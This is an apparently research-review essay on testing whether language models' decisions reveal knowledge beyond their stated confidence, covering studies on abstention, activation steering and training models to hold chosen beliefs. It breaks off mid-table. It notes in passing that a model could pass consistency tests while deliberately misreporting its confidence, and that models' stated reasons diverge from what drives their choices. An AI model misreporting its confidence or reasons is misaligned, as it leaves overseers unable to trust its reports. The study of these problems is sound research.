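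A tester can look for evidence of doubt by offering the model a choice between a prize if the claim is false and a lottery with a 30% chance of the same prize. If the model prefers the bet against the claim, its credence in the claim is below 0.7. A dislike of unknown odds can't explain that preference, because it would have pushed the model towards the lottery.

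## Testing whether actions reveal more than stated confidence

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 claims, and a tester then lets it act on each claim or decline. It acts on 70 claims, of which 63 (90%) are true, and declines to act on 30, of which 18 (60%) are true. The stated confidence is well calibrated, since 81 of the 100 claims are true, but it is the same for every claim, so it can't show which ones are more likely to be true. The model's choices do show this, so they reveal knowledge that is missing from its stated confidence.

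A model's choices reveal more than its stated confidence only if, among claims with the same stated confidence, the ones it acts on are more often true than the ones it doesn't. If both groups had been true 81% of the time, the choices would have added no information, however reasonable each one looked.

A tester can express the answer as a reduction in error. Giving all 100 claims a probability of 0.81 produces an average squared error of 0.154. Using 0.9 for the claims the model acted on and 0.6 for the others lowers it to 0.135, a reduction of 12%. The gap of 30 percentage points between the two groups is easy to detect with 100 claims. With the same split between acting and declining, a tester would need about 2,300 claims for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points.

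### Reports and decisions from separate conversations

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a formal test on this idea. They used the four clinical problems from their work on fitted costs. The heart disease cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a US health survey. A pediatrician built the probability models behind the fever and crying cases. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per problem, running each case five times.

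Each case briefly described a patient, such as a woman over 70 with a particular abnormality on her electrocardiogram. As before, the models gave their probabilities and their decisions in separate conversations. For the decision, the researchers asked each model whether it could make one and what it would choose if it had to. They then classified these replies as a diagnosis, a ruling-out or a deferral.

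The prompts stated no payoffs, so these decisions have no break-even threshold, and nobody knows how bad the model considers a missed case. The tests therefore had to work whatever the model's values were. They also had to allow for some randomness. Yamin and colleagues assume only that the model behaves like an agent that picks a probability q_a for each action a so as to maximise

Σ q_a × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

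Here C(q) is a cost that depends only on the choice probabilities. It must be convex, so the cost of a weighted average of two sets of choice probabilities is never more than the same weighted average of their costs. With no cost, the agent always takes the best action. Other costs describe an agent that makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, or one that tends to keep a habit from training.

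The utility of an action may depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else about the patient. Without this restriction, the theory could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model valued whatever it did in each case.

### The conditional-independence test

Such an agent's belief determines its expected utilities, which determine its choice probabilities. Any remaining variation in its choices is random and unrelated to whether the patient is ill. Among cases with the same belief, the action must therefore be statistically independent of whether the patient is ill. If the two are dependent among cases with the same reported probability, that probability can't be the belief behind the choices.

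The result also holds for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities. A cautious model declines more often at any given credence, but if it reports its credence fully, its choices still add no information about the truth. So this test, unlike a switching point, needs no correction for caution.

A model can still fail the test because its values differ between patients. Suppose the probabilities of illness it reports are slightly too low for older patients, and it also diagnoses them more readily because it thinks a missed case would harm them more. Its diagnoses would then predict illness better than its reports alone, even though it believes exactly what it reports.

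Yamin and colleagues measured the dependence in two ways. The first was conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the illness when the reported probability is already known. It was above zero for all 16 pairs of model and problem, so every pair failed the test.

For the second, they trained a statistical model to predict illness from the reported probability, with and without the action, and compared the squared errors on patients who weren't in the training data. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the error.

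| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

These results are less uniform, with the improvement clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs, four of them for heart disease. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancy as small for the strongest models, but 5% isn't negligible. If a model acted on 70 of 100 equally confident claims, as in the opening example, a 5% reduction would mean a gap of about 19 percentage points between the claims it acted on and the ones it declined. Llama's 15% would mean a gap of about 33 points.

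Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. Rescaling the reports to match how often patients were really ill didn't remove the dependence in any of the 16 pairs, and it grew in 15. The growth is probably a side effect of the rescaling, which merges neighbouring values and so loses some detail.

### The cyclic-monotonicity test

Even a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the independence test, because neither its reports nor its actions would be related to illness. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test whether actions shift in the right direction as the reported probability rises.

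With two actions, this would just mean diagnosing more often at higher probabilities. Deferral complicates things, because a sensible model may defer most in the middle of the range. The solution is to give each action a number d, which is how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. The average d of the model's choices must never fall as the reported probability rises from p to p′:

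Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a

Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.6 for deferring and 0 for ruling the illness out. At a reported probability of 20%, a model diagnoses 10% of the time and defers 20% of the time, so d averages 0.22. At 50%, it diagnoses 20% of the time and defers 50%, so d averages 0.50. At 80%, it diagnoses 70% of the time and defers 20%, so d averages 0.82. The model passes because the average rises with the reported probability, even though deferrals rise and then fall.

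This is a special case of a condition called cyclic monotonicity. If we arrange any set of cases in a loop and give each case the choice probabilities that the model used for the next one, total expected utility can't go up. The exchange keeps the same patterns of choice and the same total cost, so if it raised expected utility, the agent would have been choosing badly in at least one case.

Since nobody knows the model's values, the researchers sorted the reports into five groups, from lowest to highest, and searched for values of d that made the average rise at every step. Nine of the 16 pairs were strictly monotone, meaning that some set of values made every step clearly positive. Six more were consistent with an average that never falls. The remaining pair, Llama on fever, was not consistent with such an average under any values of d.

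The test is lenient because the search may settle on odd values, such as ones that make deferral the best response to a patient who is certainly ill. None of the models was strictly monotone on diabetes, but this doesn't necessarily mean confusion, because a model's rate of choosing an action has little room to rise if it makes nearly the same choice in every case.

### Why passing does not prove belief

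Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that anyone can test with such data without knowing the agent's utility. If the reports and choices meet both conditions, an agent that really believes the reports could behave exactly as the model did.

The proof constructs this agent. By a theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, any cyclically monotone choices maximise expected utility minus some convex penalty. An agent with that utility and penalty chooses each action with the same probability as the model at every reported probability. Among cases with the same report, the model's actions are independent of illness, so the agent also matches how the model's actions and the outcomes occur together. The data contain only reports, actions and outcomes, so no further test on them could distinguish the model from the agent.

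Such an agent is possible, but the model may not be one. A model that reports and acts at random passes the weak form of both tests, because its choices never shift and so can't shift in the wrong direction. Yamin and colleagues add that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

A model that halved every credence before reporting it could also pass these tests. With only two possible states, ill or well, both conditions depend on the order of the reports and not on their size, so the model could report 40% whenever its credence was 80% and still pass. Stated payoffs would reveal the mismatch, because at a penalty of 3 the model would act on claims it had reported at 40%, below the break-even threshold of 75%. Unlike these tests, varying the stakes can therefore check the scale of a model's reported confidence.

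A model can also pass the decision tests when its reported probabilities break the rules of probability. For example, a patient's probability of diabetes should equal the average of the probabilities with and without high blood pressure, weighted by how likely high blood pressure is. The models broke such rules by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests weren't consistently better at following them.

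### Noisy reports and the value of a second one

Failing the independence test is also less informative than it seems, because a model's reports are noisy. In these experiments, reports on the same case varied between conversations with a standard deviation of about 0.10. An action is another noisy sign of what the model believes, so it adds information to a report even when both come from the same belief.

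Suppose a calibrated model holds half of its claims with a credence of 0.9 and half with 0.6. It reports the correct credence 80% of the time and the other one 20% of the time. In a separate conversation, it acts on 80% of the claims it holds at 0.9 and 20% of those it holds at 0.6, and declines the rest. Of the claims it reports at 90%, 84% are true. Among these, the ones it acts on are true 88% of the time and the ones it declines 75% of the time. The model fails the independence test, but a second report would have separated the claims just as well as its actions did.

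A fair comparison would therefore compare a report plus an action with two reports. Yamin and colleagues collected five reports for each case, so they could make this comparison, but their published one adds only the action, not a second report. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for the probability five times, each time in a fresh conversation that mentions no actions or payoffs, and averages the replies, which is a simple way to reduce the noise. If the replies vary independently, averaging cuts a standard deviation of 0.10 to about 0.04.

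Unstable reports may explain much of Llama's result. Saying in the prompt that squared error would determine the score gives a model no reason to change an honest report, but it moved Llama's probabilities by 0.22 on average. The other models' probabilities moved about as much as they did between identical prompts. On diabetes, where Llama's actions helped most, its reports moved by 0.25 with the new prompt but by only 0.04 when the prompt stayed the same, so repeating one prompt would have made them look reliable. Instability can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's reports on heart disease were much steadier and its actions still cut the error by 22%.

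Smolin and Wilder's method, which infers one belief from many responses, already allows for such noise. For the best of their models, a single stated probability had over 90% as much power to predict the model's other responses as all the remaining responses together. Once they had inferred a capable model's belief from everything it said and did, its decisions usually added little information about the outcome. The 90% figure measures how well stated probabilities predict behaviour, not truth, but it suggests that actions add less when the model is strong and the tester measures its confidence well.

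### Confidence as a sign of commitment

So far, the worry has been that a model's reports omit something its actions reveal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises another worry, that reports and actions share something that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The questions came from SimpleQA, with three wrong options added to each, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options. In a separate call, the model saw its answer and rated its confidence, either on a ten-step scale of phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Later, it saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. The earlier prompts didn't mention this choice. Kumaran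 also computed a confidence for each answer from its token probabilities and calibrated it on other questions.

Each measure had two AUROCs, one for predicting whether the model would abstain and one for predicting whether the answer was right. The decision–truth gap, as Kumaran calls it, is the first minus the second. The median gap across the eight pairs of model and question set was +0.13 for the worded scale, +0.20 for numerical confidence (leaving out one pair in which nearly every report was 100), and +0.018 for token probabilities. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

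The choice had no stated payoffs, and the prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The gaps for stated confidence remained, so the warning didn't cause them.

Kumaran's abstention rates also show how well the choice to abstain predicted whether an answer was wrong. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the abstention rates for wrong and right answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained on 84.6% of its wrong answers and 65.1% of its right ones, so the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.195/2, or about 0.60. The last three columns of the table compare AUROCs for predicting correctness.

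| Model and questions | Abstained when right | Abstained when wrong | Choice | Worded confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 62.2% | 75.1% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 14.1% | 16.9% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 65.1% | 84.6% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, SimpleQA | 6.8% | 13.1% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 78.1% | 85.0% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
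| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 2.4% | 10.3% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 60.8% | 78.9% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | 18.1% | 40.5% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The choice did worse than worded confidence in six of the eight rows and about equally well in the other two. Token probabilities did best in every row. The comparison puts the choice at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a single yes or no can't rank the answers within each group. Choices at several penalties would produce switching points, which can rank them. But these figures don't support the idea that one decision shows what a model knows better than its stated confidence does.

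### What remains after removing the evidence

A decision–truth gap doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything unrelated to the truth. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 70%, its stated confidence would predict its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, no matter how weakly it predicted correctness.

Kumaran therefore tried to remove the evidence from stated confidence, using token-probability confidence as a stand-in for it. The method fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probabilities, then subtracts the prediction from the actual stated confidence. If the line predicts 0.75 for an answer and the stated confidence is 0.85, the remainder is +0.10. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were only evidence plus reporting errors, the remainder should predict neither correctness nor the choice. If stated confidence also included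 a separate readiness to commit, the remainder should predict only the choice.

When Kumaran removed token probabilities from worded confidence, the remainder predicted the choice with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The reverse procedure, which removes stated confidence from token probabilities, left a remainder that predicted both the choice (0.63) and correctness (0.69). When Kumaran also controlled for whether each answer was right, worded confidence kept 17% to 92% of its above-chance power to predict the choice, depending on the model and the questions.

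In several cases, the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, meaning that answers with higher stated confidence than the line predicted were more often wrong. Kumaran treats this reversal as strong evidence against the view that stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of the truth. But the subtraction itself could produce the reversal. When a model gives nearly every answer the same top rating, subtracting the line's prediction leaves little except reversed token-probability confidence. On MMLU-Pro, 98.6% of Gemma 4's numerical reports were exactly 100. The remainder's AUROC was 0.215, close to the 0.21 that would result from reversing token-probability confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.79. Worded reports also tend to bunch near the top, so the same effect may have lowered some of their figures.

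The effect can't explain the other half of the result, because it would also make the remainder worse at predicting the choice. A separate analysis that combines all three measures in one prediction is less susceptible to the effect and supports the same conclusion. In predicting correctness, each verbal measure typically accounted uniquely for about 2% of the explained variation, compared with 42% to 87% for token probabilities.

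It is unclear what the shared component is. Kumaran describes it as readiness to commit, but a mistaken belief would look the same. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Toronto is the capital of Canada. It will state high confidence in the claim and act on it. If its token probabilities favor Toronto less strongly, both the stated confidence and the action will go beyond the evidence in those probabilities. The part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain would then predict the model's choice but not whether the claim is true, even without a separate inclination to commit. On this reading, Kumaran's result supports stated confidence as a measure of what a model believes but counts against it as a measure of what the model knows. Kumaran allows for something like this, noting that confidence can be genuine without being well calibrated.

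### Evidence from inside the models

Kumaran also looked for the two signals in Gemma 4's internal activity, using simple classifiers called linear probes. The probes used the model's state just after its answer, before the prompt about abstaining. One predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. Gemma 3's results after the answer were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64.

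The gap between 0.94 for the later choice and 0.66 for correctness is partly expected. The model's own computation produces the choice, so traces of it should be inside the model. But whether the answer is right depends on facts that the model may never have learned, so no probe could recover them from it.

The directions of the two signals in the model's internal state are better evidence that they are distinct. The direction that best predicted whether the model would abstain was almost exactly at right angles to the one that best predicted correctness. Along the first direction, the answers fell into two fairly separate clusters, and the smaller held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 later abstained. So whether the model would stand by an answer was largely settled before it was asked. Pushing its state along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often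 it abstained.

Four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, showed the same behavioural pattern. Their median decision–truth gap for worded confidence was +0.16, over 16 pairs of model and question set. Token probabilities are a poor proxy for evidence in these models because the uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning and is mostly gone when the model writes its answer. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. The claim that token probabilities are closer to the truth therefore applies mainly to models that answer immediately, which most leading models no longer do.

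### The comparison that would decide

The two sets of results are compatible, because an action can reveal some knowledge that a rough report missed and still share many of the report's errors. If Yamin and colleagues' finding still holds when the model gives extra reports, a tester should collect actions as well as stated confidence. But if Kumaran's finding holds generally, agreement between actions and stated confidence is weak evidence that either is right, because one mistaken assessment could produce both.

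Each study lacks the measurement needed to settle whether actions reveal knowledge that other measures miss. Yamin and colleagues didn't include token probabilities, which might have revealed the same knowledge as the actions. Kumaran didn't test whether the choice predicts correctness among answers with the same stated confidence. Neither study varied the stakes.

The next table splits the 100 claims from the opening example by token-probability confidence. The numbers are invented, but their totals match that example, where 63 of 70 claims were true when the model acted and 18 of 30 were true when it declined.

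| Token-probability confidence | True when the model acts | True when it declines |
|---|---|---|
| High | 56 of 56 | 6 of 6 |
| Low | 7 of 14 | 12 of 24 |

Within each row, the claims the model acts on are as likely to be true as the claims it doesn't act on. The actions looked informative only because the model tended to act on claims with high token probabilities. If the low row had been 13 of 14 and 6 of 24, the actions would have revealed knowledge missing from both the report and the token probabilities.

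A full version of this comparison would predict whether new claims are true, adding one source of information at a time. The first would be the model's accuracy on questions of that kind, and perhaps other models' accuracy on the same question, so that actions get no credit for reflecting a question's general difficulty. The second would be token-probability confidence, or agreement across repeated answers for models that reason at length. The third would be stated confidence, averaged over several conversations, and the last would be the model's switching points. A parallel version would replace the actions in the last step with the same number of extra reports of confidence.

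If switching points improve the predictions at the last step, and by more than the extra reports do, actions reveal knowledge that the other measures miss. If switching points help only when token probabilities are left out, they are an indirect measure of the same information. They could still be useful, since many developers don't release token probabilities for their reasoning models, and an outside tester can always offer the model a choice.

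## Checking by intervention that the test measures belief

A model's confidence and its choices can rise and fall together even if the choices don't depend on the confidence. For example, familiar names might make a model both report high confidence in an answer and be more willing to answer. A tester who inferred credences from those choices would be measuring how familiar the names were.

An intervention can separate these possibilities. The model with a credence of 0.8 that the Danube passes through ten countries answers at a penalty of 3 because its credence is above the threshold of 0.75. If a tester lowers its credence to 0.6 without changing the penalty, it should start declining. If the tester instead raises the penalty to 9 without changing the evidence, it should also decline, but its credence should still be 0.8.

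*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tries both kinds of change. The experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B on SimpleQA questions, each with four options. It has four phases. The models must answer in the first, may decline in the second, have their internal state altered in the third, and receive a threshold to follow in the fourth. The lead author, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, also wrote the later study of reported confidence and commitment.

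### Free choices and the thresholds behind them

When the models had to answer, the researchers recorded how much probability each model gave to its chosen option. They then used another 1,000 questions to rescale these values to match the model's accuracy. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its answer and asked for a confidence rating in words. They had not yet mentioned the option to decline, so it can't have influenced either measure.

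The researchers then asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, which was to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. To find the confidence at which each model switched, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

P(decline) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It equals one-half when x is zero, so a model is equally likely to answer or decline when the sum in brackets is zero. "Difficulty" is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, so a higher score means an easier question. For Qwen3-Next, b₀ is 3.017, b₁ is −4.510 and difficulty has almost no effect, so the implicit threshold is 3.04/4.51, or 0.675.

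The last column of the table gives the penalty that would set the same threshold.

| Model | Declined | Implicit threshold | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0% | 74% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.6 |

GPT-4o therefore behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were about three times the reward for a right one, though the prompt specified neither. These thresholds depend on the prompt as well as the model. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and a similar warning roughly doubled GPT-4o's abstention rate in Kumaran's later study.

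Confidence predicted GPT-4o's choices better than the question's difficulty, its topic and form, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. The standardised effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other factor tested. An extra 0.1 of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. But confidence alone scored only 0.106 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, so most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices had other causes or was noise.

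The confidence ratings given in words also improved the predictions in all four models, although they were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits Kumaran's later finding that confidence reports track commitment more closely than correctness.

### Steering confidence inside a model

The evidence so far is correlational. To change confidence directly, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers (a vector) to a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. This requires access to the model's internals, so they did it only with Gemma.

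To build the vector, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it had the option to decline. They picked 25 on which its best answer was far ahead of the option to decline (average confidences of 0.64 and 0.12) and 25 on which the two were close (0.29 and 0.27). The vector was the average difference between Gemma's internal states in the two groups. Adding the vector should raise Gemma's confidence, and subtracting it should lower that confidence.

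Steering had a very large effect on 500 new questions. Gemma declined about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. The two steered rates are averages over the eleven layers where the researchers applied the vector.

They then asked whether the vector moved confidence from the option to decline towards the real answers, or changed the rule by which Gemma turned a given confidence into a choice. In a mediation analysis, which splits an effect between possible pathways, the movement of confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the change of rule for 26.2%. The share for confidence comes from multiplying two steps. Each unit of steering moved confidence by 0.11, and each unit of that movement changed the log-odds of declining by −5.15, which gives about −0.55 out of a total effect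 of −0.82. Controlling for difficulty raised this share to 71.0%.

This is weaker evidence about belief than it looks. Gemma gives the most probable option, so it declines exactly when declining is more probable than every real answer. The researchers measured the change in confidence as the change in the gap between declining and the real answers. Because this measure is so close to the choice itself, it was almost bound to account for most of the effect. The vector has a similar problem, because the researchers built it by comparing cases where declining was unattractive with cases where it was nearly as attractive as answering. It may represent a readiness to answer, either alongside or instead of a belief that the answer is right.

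A cleaner version would build the vector from the phase in which Gemma couldn't decline, and check that adding it changes the confidence Gemma states in a fixed answer. Kumaran's later experiment came closer to this by steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence. The tester could also offer bets both for and against the answer. If the vector raises Gemma's confidence in its answer, Gemma should accept more bets on the answer and fewer against it, whereas if the vector only makes Gemma readier to act, it should accept more of both.

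The researchers also trained simple classifiers on Gemma's internal state from just before it answered. These could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only modestly well (AUROC 0.59). After the researchers accounted for token probabilities and stated confidence, whatever else the state contained about correctness didn't help predict when Gemma would decline (AUROC 0.51). For this model and these questions, then, the choice to decline doesn't seem to draw on knowledge that token probabilities and stated confidence don't capture.

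### Changing the threshold

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100 without writing the number down, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. Otherwise, they were to reply "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, using the same 1,000 questions each time.

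Models declined more often as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, threshold and confidence had standardised effects of about the same size (1.03 and 1.09), and the next largest effect was 0.22. If GPT-4o had an even chance of declining at a 50% threshold, raising the threshold to 90% would increase that chance to about 79%.

The models did not follow the instruction closely, though. The table shows what the fitted models predict for an answer held with 80% confidence. The last column shows how much the threshold must rise for the chance of declining to go from 20% to 80%.

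| Model | Threshold at which it declines half the time | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 80% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 86 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 62% | 46 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 96% | 109 points |

GPT-4o was far too cautious. The fitted line implies that at a threshold of 0%, where it should always answer, GPT-4o would usually decline if its confidence was below about 54%. It also gave its own confidence 1.8 times as much weight as the threshold.

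The figures for Gemma and DeepSeek differ from the published ones, which are 53.5% and 75.7%. The published figures set the difficulty score to zero, which describes a question that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs. At the average difficulty, the same coefficients give the values in the table. DeepSeek then looks much too willing to answer instead of almost perfectly compliant. (For GPT-4o, difficulty makes little difference.)

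DeepSeek's 109 points is wider than the full range of thresholds the instruction could set, so at a fixed confidence, no change of threshold could make it switch from usually answering to usually declining. Some of this gradual response must come from how confidence was measured. The researchers used the confidence recorded in the first phase, and a model's confidence in the same answer may have changed by the time it was given the threshold.

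### Whether belief stays put when the stakes change

The researchers conclude that the thresholds changed the models' decision rule and left their confidence largely unchanged. Their main evidence is that confidence measured in the first phase still predicted choices at every threshold. But they measured it before any model saw a threshold, so the thresholds could not have affected that measurement. The fact that it still predicted choices shows only that at least some of the original belief survived.

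Token probabilities from the threshold prompt can't show whether the test measures belief, because they mix the belief with the decision. GPT-4o's choices correlated at −0.91 with confidence measured this way and at only 0.11 with the threshold, which means the threshold had already affected the probabilities. With confidence measured in the first phase, the correlations were −0.69 for confidence and 0.63 for the threshold.

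A more useful comparison is how often GPT-4o's top answer stayed the same. Leaving aside the option to decline, the answer it chose in the first phase was still its most probable one in 82.0% of cases when it was free to decline, and in 81.6% when it also had a threshold to follow. So the offer to decline seems to have changed some answers, much as Ramsey feared that offering a bet would, but the thresholds had almost no further effect.

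RiskEval gives more direct evidence: models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. But their choices hardly changed either, so neither experiment shows a model whose choices change with the stakes while its confidence stays the same. A tester could look for such a model by stating the threshold, then asking for its confidence in one copy of the conversation and offering the choice in another.

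### Why other models seemed to ignore the stakes

Using confidence and responding to stakes are different abilities, which partly explains the apparent conflict between these results and the flat responses in RiskEval and in Moon's experiments. In Moon's tests, OLMo 2 32B used its confidence but did not respond to stakes. The free-choice and steering phases show only that confidence affects which questions a model declines, and nothing in RiskEval contradicts that.

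The threshold phase conflicts with the flat results, and the clearest explanation comes from Gemma. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, where it should decline every question. The researchers used the paraphrase with which it did. Prompts meant to be equivalent could thus make the same model look almost unresponsive or very responsive to the threshold on the same questions.

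Choosing the prompt by its result is reasonable for studying how models follow a threshold when they do, but it can't show how often they do in general. The researchers also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had declined only 4% of questions when free to do so. A tester who wants a general answer should choose the prompt wording using a separate set of questions and report the results for every paraphrase.

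The tasks also differed. RiskEval's models had to work out the threshold from the penalty, often for expert problems. In this experiment, the models saw the threshold as a percentage, compared it with their confidence in a short fact, and declined by picking a numbered option. Stating the threshold can't be the whole explanation, because Moon also stated it and still found flat responses, mostly in smaller models that answered in free text. Writing down a confidence before deciding can't be the whole explanation either, because the models in this experiment had instructions not to do so, while RiskEval's models stated a confidence with each answer and still ignored the penalties.

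### Changing the evidence behind a choice

A tester can also change the information a model receives, which requires no access to its internals. Freedman and Toni did this to find out whether the reasons models give for their choices are the ones that affect those choices. When models chose between options such as two drugs, the attribute they named as most important often differed from the one that had carried the most weight in their past choices.

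In a fresh conversation, the researchers asked the model to score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. The attribute it scored highest matched the weights 61.3% of the time, about as often as the attribute it had named, so asking more carefully didn't help. The model named a different attribute from the one the weights indicated in 42.0% of cases where the two most influential attributes were nearly tied, and in 11.0% of cases where one was clearly ahead.

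To see which account was closer to the truth, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the two disagreed and removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions of both options. Removing the attribute that the weights indicated changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Because missing information might itself affect a choice, they also tested setting the attribute to "medium" for both options, which changed the choice in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively.

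Even the lower figures may overstate how accurate the stated reasons are. When the researchers repeated a problem with the options or attributes in a different order, or ran it again unchanged, about 27% of pairs of choices disagreed. Many of the changes after removing the named attribute could therefore be ordinary instability. In these cases, the model's past choices predicted what would change its next choice better than its own account did. That supports inferring a model's dispositions from its choices, but it doesn't show that a switching point measures a credence.

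### Beliefs that the experimenter has set

If an ordinary model's stated confidence disagrees with its actions, a tester can't tell which measure is wrong, because nobody knows what the model really believes. One way to address this is to train a model to hold a chosen belief, then check both measures against that belief.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set came from the same belief about oneself, which was one of six: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. The reactions almost never named the belief. To check whether the models had picked it up, the researchers gave them a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds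 of question that the training hadn't covered, such as how the speaker would cope or explain an event, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

The researchers had predicted that models trained to believe they were incapable would choose "I don't know" more often. They tested this in three models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Without that option, the accuracy of the "incapable" and "capable" versions differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers then added the option and looked at questions that both versions had answered correctly without it. On these, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" version did. In Qwen3-8B, the average probability was 20.3%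 for the "incapable" version and 3.6% for the "capable" one. Few of the training replies contained the phrase "I don't know", and it was no more common in the "incapable" set than in the "worthless" one.

Wu and colleagues also measured stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows how much each negative belief changed a model's stated confidence and its probability of choosing "I don't know", compared with the matching positive belief. Wu and colleagues don't explicitly compare these two effects.

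| Model | Worthless: confidence | Worthless: "I don't know" | Incapable: confidence | Incapable: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.44 | +2.7 points | −2.33 | +6.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.39 | +0.8 points | −1.50 | +15.8 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −1.41 | +7.4 points | −0.73 | +11.9 points |

Both beliefs lowered stated confidence, by almost the same amount in two of the models. Only one of the beliefs is about ability, and it had the larger effect on the choice to say "I don't know" in every model, especially Qwen3-8B. That choice distinguished the two beliefs better than the confidence ratings did. This is some of the better evidence that actions can reveal something stated confidence misses, although the ratings came from a separate task and all three models are small.

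It is less clear what the choice revealed, because a model trained to believe that it is incapable may doubt its answers more or may be less inclined to try. The "incapable" models were also more likely to stop after hearing that an answer was wrong, which fits either explanation. Wu and colleagues set no payoffs and didn't vary the stakes, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Offering the models bets against their answers could separate them, since only a model that doubts its answer should be readier to accept such a bet.

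### Implanting a claim at graded strengths

A model's belief about itself affects how it responds to every question at once. To validate switching points, a tester would instead want to set the model's credence in a single claim to several known levels and check whether the switching point shifts to match.

Invented facts make this possible. A tester could write several thousand documents (travel diaries, local news, complaints to a harbour office) about three ferries that don't exist. Across 100 dated sailings each, one ferry leaves on time on 60% of days, another on 80% and the third on 95%. After training on the documents, the model has to decide whether to act on the claim that a given ferry left on time on a date that none of the documents mention. If it has learned the frequencies and chooses by average score, it should make these choices:

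| Sailings on time | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 | λ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | act | decline | decline | decline |
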